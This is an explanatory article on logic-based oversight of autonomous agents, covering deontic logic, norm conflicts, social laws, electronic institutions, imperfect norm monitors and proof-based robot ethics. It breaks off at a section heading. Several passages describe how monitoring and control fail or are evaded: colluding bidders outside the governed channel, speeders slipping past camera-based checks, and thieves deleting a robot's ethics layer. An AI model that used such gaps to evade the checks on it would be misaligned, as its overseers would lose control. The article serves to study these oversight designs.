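# Logic-based oversight of autonomous agents and the settling of ethical conflicts between them

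## What it means to oversee agents by logic

Logic-based oversight means using formal logic or explicit written rules to watch artificial agents, judge their conduct and settle conflicts between them. An agent here is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. An overseer is any system that watches other agents and can block their actions, judge them or settle their conflicts. This work goes back to the 1990s and draws on moral philosophy and legal reasoning as much as on computer science.

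Suppose Anna and Ben each have a scheduling assistant, a program that negotiates meetings with other people's assistants. Anna tells hers to arrange a meeting for Thursday and to accept no refusal without a reason. Ben has a hospital appointment that day, so he tells his to keep Thursday free and to give nobody the reason. Both programs are working correctly, but they cannot both carry out their instructions. A third program, which runs the shared calendar, must decide whether to order Ben's assistant to give the reason, let it refuse without one, let it invent an excuse, or pass the question to a person. This example simplifies a case in *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015), in which a user is willing to tell one colleague the reason for an absence but not another, and all three still need to find a time to meet.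 Belloni and colleagues ask whether the user's assistant may lie.

An overseer may have any of four jobs. A governor checks an agent's proposed action against rules before the agent carries it out. For example, it stops Ben's assistant from sending a draft message that mentions the hospital. A judging agent assesses whether another agent acted rightly, typically after the event, such as whether Ben's assistant did wrong by sending that message. An adjudicator receives conflicting claims from several agents and decides what to believe or recommend. If Anna's assistant reports that Ben accepted the Thursday slot and Ben's assistant reports that he never did, the adjudicator must deal with that question of fact before any privacy rule can help. The fourth job is to combine the values of several stakeholders, the people or bodies whose norms a system ought to respect. Even if everyone agrees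 about what happened on Thursday, they may still need a policy that gives some weight to both Anna's wish for openness and Ben's wish for privacy.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, makes part of this division. It separates programs that judge an action from programs that select one, and it counts restricting unacceptable actions as a kind of selection. The distinctions matter because the jobs require different information. A governor has to work quickly from a forecast, while a judging agent has a record but may also need to know what the other agent believed and intended. A governor that blocks every forbidden message may be useless for telling which of two witnesses is wrong.

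### Where conflicts arise

A norm is a rule that sets what an agent must, may or must not do under stated conditions. Two norms conflict when both apply and no agent can obey both. Belloni and colleagues, writing for the French ETHICAA project on ethics and autonomous agents, identify such conflicts within a single agent, between an agent and a person, and between several agents.

The self-driving car described by Belloni and colleagues has an internal conflict. Another car charges at it on a two-lane road. If it stays in its lane, the collision will be the other car's fault, but if it swerves, it breaks the highway code and may cause a different accident. Their drone has a conflict with its operator. A failure forces it to crash either on an outpost where the operator's relatives are or on a small village. The operator has the authority to choose, but may have personal reasons that the drone's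 model doesn't include. Their diabetes monitor has to handle a conflict between a patient who wants sweets for once and a physician who relies on it to report what the patient eats. The two scheduling assistants are an example of conflict between agents. Belloni and colleagues also list conflicts between an agent and the principles of the larger system it belongs to. The calendar case is partly of this kind, since the office as a whole has an interest in finding a slot.

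How a conflict can be settled depends largely on where it arises. If it is within one agent, ranking the agent's rules may be enough. If it is between an agent and a person, someone has to specify who has authority. Agents with different owners may have no shared rules or central control, so a separate overseer has the most to do in conflicts between them.

### The logic of obligation

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) credits Georg Henrik von Wright with making it a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951. The usual method takes obligation as basic and defines the rest from it. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not". Then p is permitted, P p, when there is no obligation that not-p: P p = ¬O ¬p. And p is forbidden, F p, when not-p is obligatory: F p = O ¬p. One duty therefore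 has three equivalent forms:

- O a: Ben's assistant must answer Anna's request.
- F ¬a: It must not leave the request unanswered.
- ¬P ¬a: It has no permission to leave the request unanswered.

If neither p nor its opposite is obligatory, p is optional. These definitions make everything obligatory, forbidden or optional, so they have no separate category for matters the rules don't cover, such as a website's storage of search data before any law covered it. Whoever writes an overseer has to decide whether such matters count as permitted.

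Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system, adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic. The first is O(p → q) → (O p → O q), which means that if it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be. The second is O p → ¬O ¬p, which rules out obligations to both p and ¬p. Another rule, included mostly for convenience, makes every logical truth obligatory. In the standard semantics, O p is true when p holds in every acceptable world, and there is always at least one such world. "Ought A" and "ought not A" therefore can't both be true, because A would have to be both true and false in an acceptable world.

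People nevertheless give such pairs of orders, and make such pairs of promises, all the time. This is what the logic does with them:

1. O r: Ben's assistant must give the reason.
2. O ¬r: Ben's assistant must not give the reason.
3. O q, for any q whatever: Ben's assistant must, for instance, delete everyone's calendar.

Line 3 still follows without the axiom against opposite obligations. The remaining principles merge the two duties into one duty to bring about r and not-r. A contradiction implies every sentence, and whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory, so q is obligatory. Logicians call this deontic explosion. Since q can be any sentence or its opposite, everything becomes both obligatory and forbidden. One pair of conflicting instructions would therefore make the verdicts of an overseer built on this logic worthless on every matter, not just the disputed message.

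Each step of that derivation suggests a repair. A logician can refuse to merge duties, limit what follows from a duty, or stop contradictions from implying everything. But all three repairs also block reasonable inferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has conflicting duties about meeting Jones. He also has a duty to visit Tom and, if he visits Tom, to hand him a letter. The letter has nothing to do with Jones, yet under any of the three repairs the duty to hand it over no longer follows. Newer "adaptive" logics suspend the troublesome principles only for the obligations in conflict, which seems well suited to an overseer with hundreds of rules and one clash among them.

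Most clashes are also less direct than "give it" and "do not give it". An agent due at two meetings at ten o'clock could attend either one, and attending one is not the negation of attending the other. But if the logic merges the two duties into a duty to attend both, and also contains the principle that ought implies can, the two appointments are enough to produce a contradiction.

### Duties that follow a breach

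Some duties arise only because someone has broken another one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* mentions the fine for an overdue library book, and works through a broken promise:

1. O k: You ought to keep your promise to help a friend on Friday.
2. ¬k → O a: If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise on Saturday.
3. ¬k: You do not keep it.

Lines 2 and 3 correctly imply that you ought to apologise. But standard deontic logic combines this with line 1 to conclude that you ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. Now add a harmless fourth sentence, that it ought to be that if you keep the promise you do not apologise. With line 1, this implies a duty not to apologise, so four sentences describing an ordinary situation produce a contradiction. Roderick Chisholm published the puzzle in 1963. Rewriting the conditionals removes the contradiction,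 but only by making one of the four sentences follow from another, and in plain English they are independent.

The usual answer is a separate operator for conditional duties, O(a | ¬k), read here as "given that you break the promise, you ought to apologise". Logicians disagree about when a conditional duty becomes unconditional. Some let the facts trigger it, so if you did break the promise, you ought to apologise. Others let only another duty trigger it, so if you ought to keep the promise, you ought to do what goes with keeping it. Accepting both without limits brings the contradiction back. Letting facts alone trigger duties is also risky. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, and that he is going to kill her. He then has a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her. A common compromise lets a fact trigger the duty only once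 nobody can change that fact. This suits an overseer that imposes penalties or orders repairs, because it acts only after the breach can no longer be changed.

### Rules with exceptions

Ordinary deduction never loses a conclusion when it gains a premise. Defeasible reasoning does: its conclusions have real support, but new information may force their withdrawal. Practical norms need it because nobody can write out all their exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* makes the point about laws of nature, where a complete list would be cumbersome and would have to include cases that no one has yet met or imagined. Tolmeijer and colleagues find the same difficulty with moral rules for machines, where an amendment for every exception ends in an extremely long rule. A defeasible rule can stay short:

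1. People normally ought to keep appointments, and you have a lunch date, so you ought to go.
2. Your child starts to choke and needs a hospital.
3. You withdraw the conclusion that you ought to go to lunch, and keep the rule about appointments.

The philosopher David Ross called such duties prima facie, meaning that each gives a good but defeasible reason to think one ought to act on it. In the lunch date example, one of the two conflicting duties plainly wins. This counts against the claim by Belloni and colleagues that there is no right way to manage ethical conflicts, only expedients such as delay, delegation, giving up some goals or looking for more data, though the claim may be true of the drone. Many of the conflicts an overseer meets should be of the easier kind, like the lunch date, and for them it needs a meta-policy, a rule that determines which of two conflicting rules prevails.

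Defeasible logic does not supply the meta-policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the systems of the early 1980s look for a stable set of conclusions, but some sets of rules have no such set and others have several that contradict each other. If Anna's and Ben's instructions are entered as two default rules of equal rank, there are two stable outcomes, one where the assistant gives the reason and one where it keeps quiet. The logic prevents the conflict from justifying unrelated actions, such as deleting someone's calendar, but a person must already have decided which outcome to prefer.

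Disputes about fact have the same structure. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in 1949 that a judge has to rule on an incomplete set of facts, those the two parties choose to present. John Pollock later distinguished two ways of defeating an inference, and an adjudicator needs both. Suppose the log of Anna's assistant shows that Ben accepted the slot. A second log that shows a refusal *rebuts* the conclusion that he accepted, because it is evidence for the opposite. The discovery that Anna's software records every opened invitation as an acceptance *undercuts* that conclusion, because it removes the reason to trust the log without providing evidence of a refusal.

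### Ethical theories as a source of rankings

If a person has to supply the ranking, they could look for it in an ethical theory, a general account of what makes actions right. Tolmeijer and colleagues compare three such theories using one scene, in which a woman on the subway steps in to protect an elderly man from teenagers who are harassing him.

Utilitarianism holds that an action is right if it produces the greatest overall well-being. The woman acted rightly because the pain she spared the man outweighs the teenagers' amusement.

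In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an action is right if it complies with the moral rules or duties that apply. For example, helping someone in distress is right because there is a duty to do so.

In virtue ethics, an action is right if the agent shows good character in doing it, such as benevolence or courage.

The doctrine of double effect is a narrower principle. It allows a harmful side effect if the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as the means to the good effect, and if the good outweighs the harm. In the standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a bomber who attacks a military target and foresees civilian deaths may be acting permissibly, while one who kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's resolve is not.

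For a programmer, these approaches differ mainly in what the overseer has to know. A utilitarian overseer needs forecasts and a measure of well-being, and counting deaths is about the only easy measure. Duties seem much closer to logic until two of them conflict, so some designers apply rules first and calculate utility when the rules disagree. Few designers have used virtue, partly because a single action doesn't reveal an agent's character. To apply double effect, the overseer needs the agent's plan, with the means labelled separately from the side effects, because both bombers leave the same number of dead and a record of outcomes cannot separate them. Even people find this distinction hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Joshua Knobe in which moral judgements appear to influence whether people call an effect intended. If so, a programmer who labels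 the effects by hand may be including a moral judgement in the data the overseer uses to reach one.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A program can behave acceptably without containing any identifiable ethics. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor gives the example of a cash machine, which pays out the right amount, checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals because its designers built it that way. He calls such a machine an implicit ethical agent. An explicit ethical agent interprets general principles to fit different situations and can work out a reasonable resolution when those principles conflict. Moor also describes a weaker class, machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, and a stronger one, full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example of full ethical agents.

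A calendar that simply never shows private entries to outsiders is implicit in this sense. A calendar is explicit if it holds "protect users' privacy" and "do not deceive colleagues" as separate norms and derives from them what Ben's assistant may write. Anyone who dislikes the result can then find the norm responsible and change it. However, Moor (2007) allowed in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree. A governor with a single rule and no way of handling a conflict differs little from the cash machine.

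## Norms and monitors in agent societies, 1992 to 2009

Computer scientists were writing rules for groups of agents before anyone called such work machine ethics. Their practical aim was to let programs by different authors share a building or a market without interfering with each other.

### Social laws

In the early 1990s a project at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, first submitted in 1992, considered how to stop such robots from obstructing one another. One person could program all the robots, but would have to start again whenever a robot came or went. The robots could instead negotiate each time they were about to collide, or appeal to a central controller, but they might then spend all their time negotiating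 or overload the controller with requests. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law to reduce the need for negotiation and central control. A social law is a set of restrictions that every programmer accepts in advance, such as having every robot keep to the right of the path so that no two meet head-on.

A social law has to restrict the robots enough that each can rely on the others, while leaving each one free to do its job. Shoham and Tennenholtz express this balance in their definition of a useful law:

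- A constraint is a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in every state where the sentence φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action.
- T(s, a, law) is the set of states in which an agent may end up if it takes action a in state s under that law. With no traffic rules, a car that turns left may complete the turn or crash. Under suitable rules, the set contains only the completed turn.
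- A legal plan picks, for every state, an action that the law allows there.
- Focal states are those between which the designer wants agents to be able to move.
- A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, some legal plan is certain to take an agent from s₁ to s₂, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it isn't useful, because no robot could go anywhere.

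Shoham and Tennenholtz's main example is a group of robots on an n by n grid. At each step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring square, and two robots collide if they are in the same square. For robots that cannot sense each other, Shoham and Tennenholtz give a law that sends them all along one winding circuit through every square, without stopping. This prevents collisions, and every robot eventually reaches its destination. But on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

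Robots that can detect their immediate neighbours can use a better law. Under this law, a coarse network of one-way streets covers the grid, with alternate rows running right and left and alternate columns running down and up. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and column traffic has priority in a tie. A robot may turn only a few times before it enters the block containing its destination, where it follows a fixed route with waiting periods. On a large grid with few robots for its width, a trip that would take a robot t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved these results for idealised robots that move in lockstep, but did not test them on physical robots.

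### How hard it is to find a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed the traffic laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the agents, and proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method of finding one stays fast as the number of states grows. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a search for a law. The task in 3-SAT is to choose truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x or y or not-z".

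1. Each clause becomes one link in a chain of states, so that satisfying clause 5 takes the agent from state 5 to state 6.
2. Each term in a clause becomes an action. The action "x" moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the action "not-x".
3. The first and last states are focal, so under a useful law the agent must be able to get through the whole chain.

No law can make both "x" and "not-x" work, because each works only if the law forbids the other. A useful law therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so any fast method for finding useful laws would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

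This matters less because designers need to find the law only once, before the system starts. Shoham and Tennenholtz also find that, if few transitions are possible from each state, the problem becomes tractable under three further conditions: the number of focal states is fixed, plans are short, and each plan always passes through the same states. If any one of these conditions is dropped, the problem is NP-complete again.

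The assumption that every agent obeys the laws is a more serious limitation. A robot can save time by entering a junction out of turn. Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that the theory had left out this problem, and that when agents have different designers, it may be irrational for them to follow some laws.

### Preventing a breach or punishing it

There are two ways to apply a norm to agents that may not want to obey it. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible but detects and punishes it. For example, a car park regiments the duty to pay if its barrier lifts only after payment, and enforces it if the exit is open but a warden fines drivers who haven't paid. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum examine both approaches in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Latin for "where there is law, there is punishment") and concentrate on enforcement.

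Regimentation is the obvious choice when a breach would cause irreparable damage. But in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) criticised most systems of the time for relying on such constraints, which severely limited the agents' autonomy. Regimentation also makes a designer's mistakes harder to work around. If the designer of a barrier forgot about ambulances, an ambulance gets stuck behind it, whereas its driver could pass a warden and explain later.

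Enforcement requires a record of what agents did and a rule for penalties. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2009), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, write such a rule in logic. If the record contains a prohibited action, the authority behind the prohibition fines the agent at the next time step. The fine works only if the agent has something to lose, and an agent with a large budget may treat it as the price of breaking the rule.

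### An electronic institution

An electronic institution is a software environment that applies written rules to agents from different owners. It relies mainly on prevention. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe a program that can run any institution written in a suitable format, and illustrate it with a double auction, a market in which both buyers and sellers name prices. The designers draw up the rules in a graphical editor called ISLANDER. AMELI then runs them as follows:

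1. An institution manager admits an agent and assigns it a governor. From then on the agent can communicate only with its governor.
2. The agent enters a meeting room and says what it wants to trade. When enough agents want the same commodity, a trade manager opens a trading room for them.
3. In the trading room, a buyer sends a bid to its governor. If the message is in the correct form, the governor forwards it to the scene manager, the program in charge of that room.
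4. The scene manager checks the bid against the room's protocol, a graph of the stages of the auction and the messages that lead from one stage to the next. The bid must match a message allowed at the current stage and satisfy any attached conditions.
5. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates the stage and sends the bid to the governors of the other agents concerned, which pass it on. If not, the buyer's governor reports the failure to the buyer, and nobody else receives the bid.

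In the demonstration, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the bid because it broke a condition in the protocol.

AMELI handles duties differently from bids. Its norms have roughly this form:

done(accept an offer at price p) ∧ ¬done(pay p) → obliged(pay p)

A governor splits each norm into two rules. One adds a payment to the agent's list of duties when the agent accepts an offer, and the other removes it when the agent pays. However, a governor can only block messages that its agent sends. It cannot make the agent pay, so if the agent never does, the payment stays on the list and the designer still needs some form of enforcement.

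Esteva and colleagues' example auction had five participants: a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers. It shows that the mechanism runs, but they report no measurements of its speed or of how well it withstands agents that try to cheat. The design also depends on complete control of the channel, because two buyers who agree on their bids by some other route can each send valid messages.

### Observers and monitors

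Many activities have no single channel that a governor could control, so an overseer has to learn about them from reports. In 2009 Sanjay Modgil and colleagues proposed a design that separates reporting from judging. Observers report what happened, and a monitor uses their reports to keep track of the state of each norm. Meneguzzi, Miles and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, applied this approach to contracts in the aerospace industry. Suppose such a contract obliges a workshop to return a repaired engine within ten days of receiving it:

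1. The norm is inactive at first.
2. An observer reports that the engine has arrived. The monitor marks the norm as active and records the deadline.
3. If an observer reports by day ten that the workshop has returned the engine, the monitor marks the norm as fulfilled.
4. If day ten passes without that report, the monitor marks the norm as violated.

The parties to the contract choose the observers and trust them to report accurately. Nothing else guarantees that the monitor reports violations when, and only when, they happen. If an observer is mistaken, the monitor will reach the wrong verdict even if it follows its procedure correctly.

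Vasconcelos and colleagues count agents as complying with a prohibition if the record contains no action that it covers, and with an obligation if the record contains an action that it covers by the time the obligation expires. A monitor that misses some reports is therefore too lenient about prohibitions and too harsh about obligations. An agent appears innocent if nobody reports its forbidden action, and a workshop that returned the engine on day nine appears guilty if nobody reports the return. An institution that fines agents automatically should treat the two kinds of verdict differently.

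More observers would help, but they cost money and would still miss some actions. In *Norm approximation for imperfect monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan change the norm instead. Their method replaces it with one that the existing monitor can check perfectly and that catches as many violations of the original as any such norm can. For example, cameras at the two ends of a one-kilometre road cannot check that a car never exceeds 50 kilometres an hour, but they can check that it takes at least 72 seconds to cover the distance. Any car that takes less time has certainly broken the limit, though a driver who speeds and then slows down enough will go undetected.

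Other researchers assume that resources for monitoring are limited. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi study which monitors to deploy when each has a cost and covers only part of the system. The monitor in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* selects which resources to use and checks compliance from incomplete information.

### Detecting and settling norm conflicts

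Even a monitor with a complete record needs a consistent set of norms to apply to it. Vasconcelos and colleagues attach numerical limits to norms, so that a computer can calculate exactly where two of them clash. In their example, one norm obliges an agent to place a sensor at a position (X, Y) on a map, with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 5 to 45. Another forbids placing the sensor where X is from 5 to 60 and Y from 15 to 40. Their program makes three checks:

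1. Can the two norms refer to the same agent, role and action? Here they can.
2. Can some position satisfy both sets of limits? Yes, any position with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 15 to 40.
3. Are the norms in force at the same time? If so, they conflict.

The program then narrows one of the norms until they no longer overlap. If it narrows the prohibition, the sensor is still forbidden in two strips, one with X from 5 up to but not including 10, and one with X above 50 and up to 60. Y runs from 15 to 40 in both. This preserves more of the original rules than the Rei policy language does, because Rei resolves a conflict by cancelling a whole norm.

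A program can detect some conflicts between norms only if it knows how actions are related. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a rescue in which a commander must evacuate stranded aid workers, but helicopter flights are banned because of bad weather. The two norms concern different actions, but the program also has a rule that evacuation consists of gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting people out, so it derives a duty to fly and detects the conflict. The commander could ask a partner team with helicopters outside the bad weather, but would then have to share intelligence, which another norm forbids. The program works out which exception each option would require and leaves the choice to people, which is sensible because an exception to the flying ban would not make the weather any less dangerous.

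Vasconcelos and colleagues use three old legal principles to decide which norm to narrow. The norm that prevails is the one from the higher authority (*lex superior*), the more recent one (*lex posterior*) or the more specific one (*lex specialis*). Their system stores such principles as policies (meta-policies in the sense used earlier), and they write out the policies for *lex superior* and *lex posterior* in full. Other researchers treat conflicting norms as arguments that attack one another.

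These principles can disagree. Another of their sensor examples shows how, once the norms have dates:

- On Monday, an officer permits agent ag1, in role r1, to place the sensor where X is 100 and Y is above 100.
- On Tuesday, an officer of the same rank forbids everyone to place it where X is 100 and Y is above 50.

On Wednesday ag1, acting in role r1, places the sensor at (100, 120). If the more recent norm prevails, ag1 has broken the rules, because Tuesday's ban covers every position in Monday's permission and so cancels it entirely. If the more specific norm prevails, Monday's permission takes precedence because it concerns one agent and a smaller area. The program then narrows the ban to exclude what the permission allows, and ag1 has done nothing wrong.

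| Who places the sensor, and where | If the newer norm prevails | If the more specific norm prevails |
|---|---|---|
| ag1 in role r1, at (100, 120) | Forbidden | Permitted |
| ag1 in role r1, at (100, 70) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Any other agent, at (100, 120) | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Agent ag1 could have avoided the problem by leaving the sensor alone, since nobody has to use a permission. The monitor, however, must decide whether to report a violation. Rank cannot settle the matter when the officers are equals. Someone has to decide in advance whether date or specificity matters more, and the right answer depends on what the officer meant on Tuesday. He may have intended to cancel all earlier permissions, or he may not have known about this one.

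If the designer makes no such decision, the outcome depends on the details of the program. The algorithm of Vasconcelos and colleagues adds norms one at a time. When no policy covers a conflict, it narrows the new norm, so Monday's permission would survive. If the designer has entered policies for both date and specificity, the algorithm narrows the older norm as soon as it finds a policy that favours the new one. The date policy favours the ban, so the ban would prevail and the specificity policy would have no effect.

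Narrowing norms can also take a lot of computation. If a new norm conflicts with n existing norms, each with c limits, the algorithm may produce cⁿ narrowed versions of it. With ten conflicting norms and three limits each, that is 59,049 versions. Removing a norm can take as much computation, because the program has to go back to the point before it added the norm and then add all the later ones again. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such extreme cases are unlikely in practice. They support the method with a prototype and the rescue scenario, and give no figures from a working system.

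### Unjust norms

All these designs apply whatever norms they receive. If the rules of the auction allowed only one company's agents to bid, AMELI would reject everyone else's bids as reliably as it rejected BIGWire's. Perfect enforcement would make an unfair rule worse, because nobody could evade it. A law can also be unfair even if it applies to every agent equally. For example, a minimum speed in a corridor excludes slow robots.

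One reply is that designers can test norms against values before they adopt them. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of ways to build ethical behaviour into software, Nallur (2020) argues that agents can be expected to behave ethically if they follow norms that have been shown to be ethical. The definition of a useful law already provides a narrow test of this kind, since designers must check before anything runs that every agent can get where it needs to go. They could add other requirements, for example that no robot ever waits more than a minute.

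But someone must first choose the values and state them precisely enough to check. Nallur also requires the norms to be ethical both individually and collectively, and the second requirement is harder to meet. In the rescue scenario, the duty to evacuate the workers and the ban on flying in bad weather would each seem ethical on its own. Together with the ban on sharing intelligence, they leave the workers stranded unless the commander breaks a rule.

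## Proving that a robot's action is permitted, 2005 to 2015

An institution can fine an agent for a late payment, but a fine cannot undo the harm when a robot wrongly switches off a patient's life support. In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, proposed that robots in settings where such harm is possible should act only if they can first prove, in a deontic logic that people have chosen, that the action is permissible. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) developed the idea into a general method.

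They preferred proof to testing because a valid proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, whereas a robot can pass every test and still fail on the next case. They chose natural deduction because they also wanted people to be able to check the reasoning, and many theorem provers produce proofs that only specialists can read. Natural deduction resembles the way mathematicians argue when they suppose something, see what follows, and drop the supposition if it leads to a contradiction.

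### How the method works

Engineers preparing a hospital robot write three sets of formulas. The first contains the ethical code, including which medical procedures are obligatory or forbidden. The second contains general truths about time, events and actions. The third describes the particular hospital, including its floor plan.

A theorem prover then searches for a proof, which is a chain of inferences from these formulas to a given statement, such as "the robot may give an injection". A second program, a model finder, searches for a possible situation in which all the formulas are true but the statement is false, which would show that no proof exists. If neither program succeeds, the robot suspends its behaviour while people work out the answer.

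Standard deontic logic can express that something ought to be the case, but not who ought to bring it about. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic by the philosopher John Horty that has two operators for agents:

- Ought(a, p): agent a ought to see to it that p.
- Does(a, p): agent a sees to it that p.

This logic is decidable, which means that a program can always work out in a finite time whether a formula is a theorem.

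### Two robots, two patients and four codes

The example is set in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient who is on life support but should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition who needs a very expensive painkiller. R1 could end the first patient's life support without authorisation, to provide organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the painkiller to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues consider four codes:

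- J, a harsh utilitarian code: Ought(R1, end life support).
- J\*: everything in J, and Ought(R2, delay the painkiller).
- O, which is closer to common sense: Ought(R2, not delay the painkiller).
- O\*: everything in O, and Ought(R1, not end life support).

They also rank the four possible outcomes. The best is that the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the painkiller on time. Delaying the painkiller alone is bad, ending life support alone is worse, and doing both is worst of all. The proof that O\* leads to the best outcome is short:

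1. O\* includes O, so R2 ought not to delay the painkiller.
2. O\* adds that R1 ought not to end life support.
3. Both robots carry out these duties.
4. The first patient therefore stays on life support and the second gets the painkiller, which is the best outcome.

| Code | What the robots must do | Outcome that follows |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support; R2 has no instruction | Worst or second worst |
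| J\* | R1 ends life support; R2 delays the painkiller | Worst |
| O | R2 gives the painkiller; R1 has no instruction | Best or second worst |
| O\* | R1 continues life support; R2 gives the painkiller | Best |

Bringsjord and colleagues report querying whether each code provably leads to the best outcome, and only O\* does. They report no such queries about the worst outcome, but that outcome follows from their formulas only under J\*.

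Step 3 is an assumption. The proof shows what happens if the robots obey O\*, but engineers still have to build robots that do. People also ranked the outcomes and must choose the code. Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference among ethical theories, and a hospital that chose J\* would get two robots that provably do the worst thing available.

Code O fails for a different reason. It contains nothing about R1, so R1 cannot use O alone to prove that ending life support is permissible or that continuing it is. Under the strict rule, R1 would have to stop and wait for people to decide, which can cause harm because a robot that stops to ask also stops delivering painkillers.

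The example needs little of the logic's power. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) restates it in standard deontic logic by putting each robot's name into the description of the act. Real hospitals would be harder to handle, and Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their method does not yet tell a robot what to do after a person has broken a duty, a case in which standard deontic logic produces contradictions. They also advise against using robots in life-or-death situations if nobody can state the governing principles clearly in English or another natural language.

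### Arkin's governor

At about the same time, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a governor for armed military robots. He named it after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the controller, which proposes actions, and the machinery that carries them out, and it examines every proposal to use lethal force.

The governor stores each rule as a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a description in plain language, a mark showing whether the rule is active, and a logical condition. Rules from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Rules for a particular mission go into short-term memory. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works through the following steps:

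1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. If any active prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. If no prohibition applies, it looks for an active obligation to use force. If there is none, it still blocks the attack.
4. If there is one, it searches for the way of attacking that would do the least harm to bystanders, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the importance of the target.

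The robot therefore may not attack merely because no rule forbids it. If no permitted attack is left, the robot holds its fire and continues its mission, and the governor tells the planning software and the operator which rule was responsible. In one simulation, the governor stopped an aircraft from attacking soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, it allowed an attack that spared a hospital and a block of flats but might have killed the people in a taxi.

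Nallur classes this kind of design as a constraint method. Like regimentation, it suits rules that must never be broken, provided that doing nothing is acceptable. Arkin assumed that this was true of holding fire. He told Robohub in an interview that the logic need not be deep, because the rules are so explicit in many cases, and that his group was using a version of the governor for health care. Doing nothing is a less acceptable default in health care. The military version also depends on identifying targets accurately. Arkin assumed this would become possible, and the simulations did not test it.

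### The "Four Steps" and the operating system

The "Four Steps" of Bringsjord and his colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu turn the proof-based proposal into an engineering procedure. Bringsjord set out the first three in a talk in 2006, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argued for the last:

1. People choose an ethical theory, principles and rules.
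2. Engineers express this choice in a deontic logic.
3. They mechanise the logic, so that a computer can reason with it.
4. They build the result into the robot's operating system, between the sensors and motors and all the higher-level programs.

One argument for the fourth step is that people can remove any software that runs above the operating system. Someone who stole a military robot could delete its ethics program and keep everything else working, much as drivers disable the speed limiters in their cars.

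Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's other argument is that programs which are harmless separately can be dangerous together. They imagine a robot that cares for a poor patient and receives a new empathy module. The robot then has these rules and facts:

1. It must take care of the patient's needs (from the empathy module).
2. The patient needs money, so taking care of his needs means giving him money.
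3. To give money, the robot must have money.
4. It can get money only by selling drugs or by some other, legal activity.
5. No legal activity is open to it.
6. Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot must not do anything illegal.

Each module passes when the robot checks it separately, but when Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave all the formulas to the theorem prover SNARK, it found the contradiction. An ethical layer could then reject the empathy module or look for the smallest change to the rules that removes the conflict.

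The example is a good argument for checking all the modules together, but a program above the operating system could do that too. Only the argument about theft depends on putting the ethical layer in the operating system, and it is weaker against thieves who can replace the operating system. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) raises a broader problem, which is that the AI needed for an ethical robot can always be exploited to make an unethical one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had not built the layer they recommended, because they had no access to the operating systems of hospital or military robots. Their working design for an existing robot platform reasoned about ethics only when it classified a situation as ethically charged, so by their own account it did not meet the requirement that every action pass through the ethical layer.

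### A robot that rescues others

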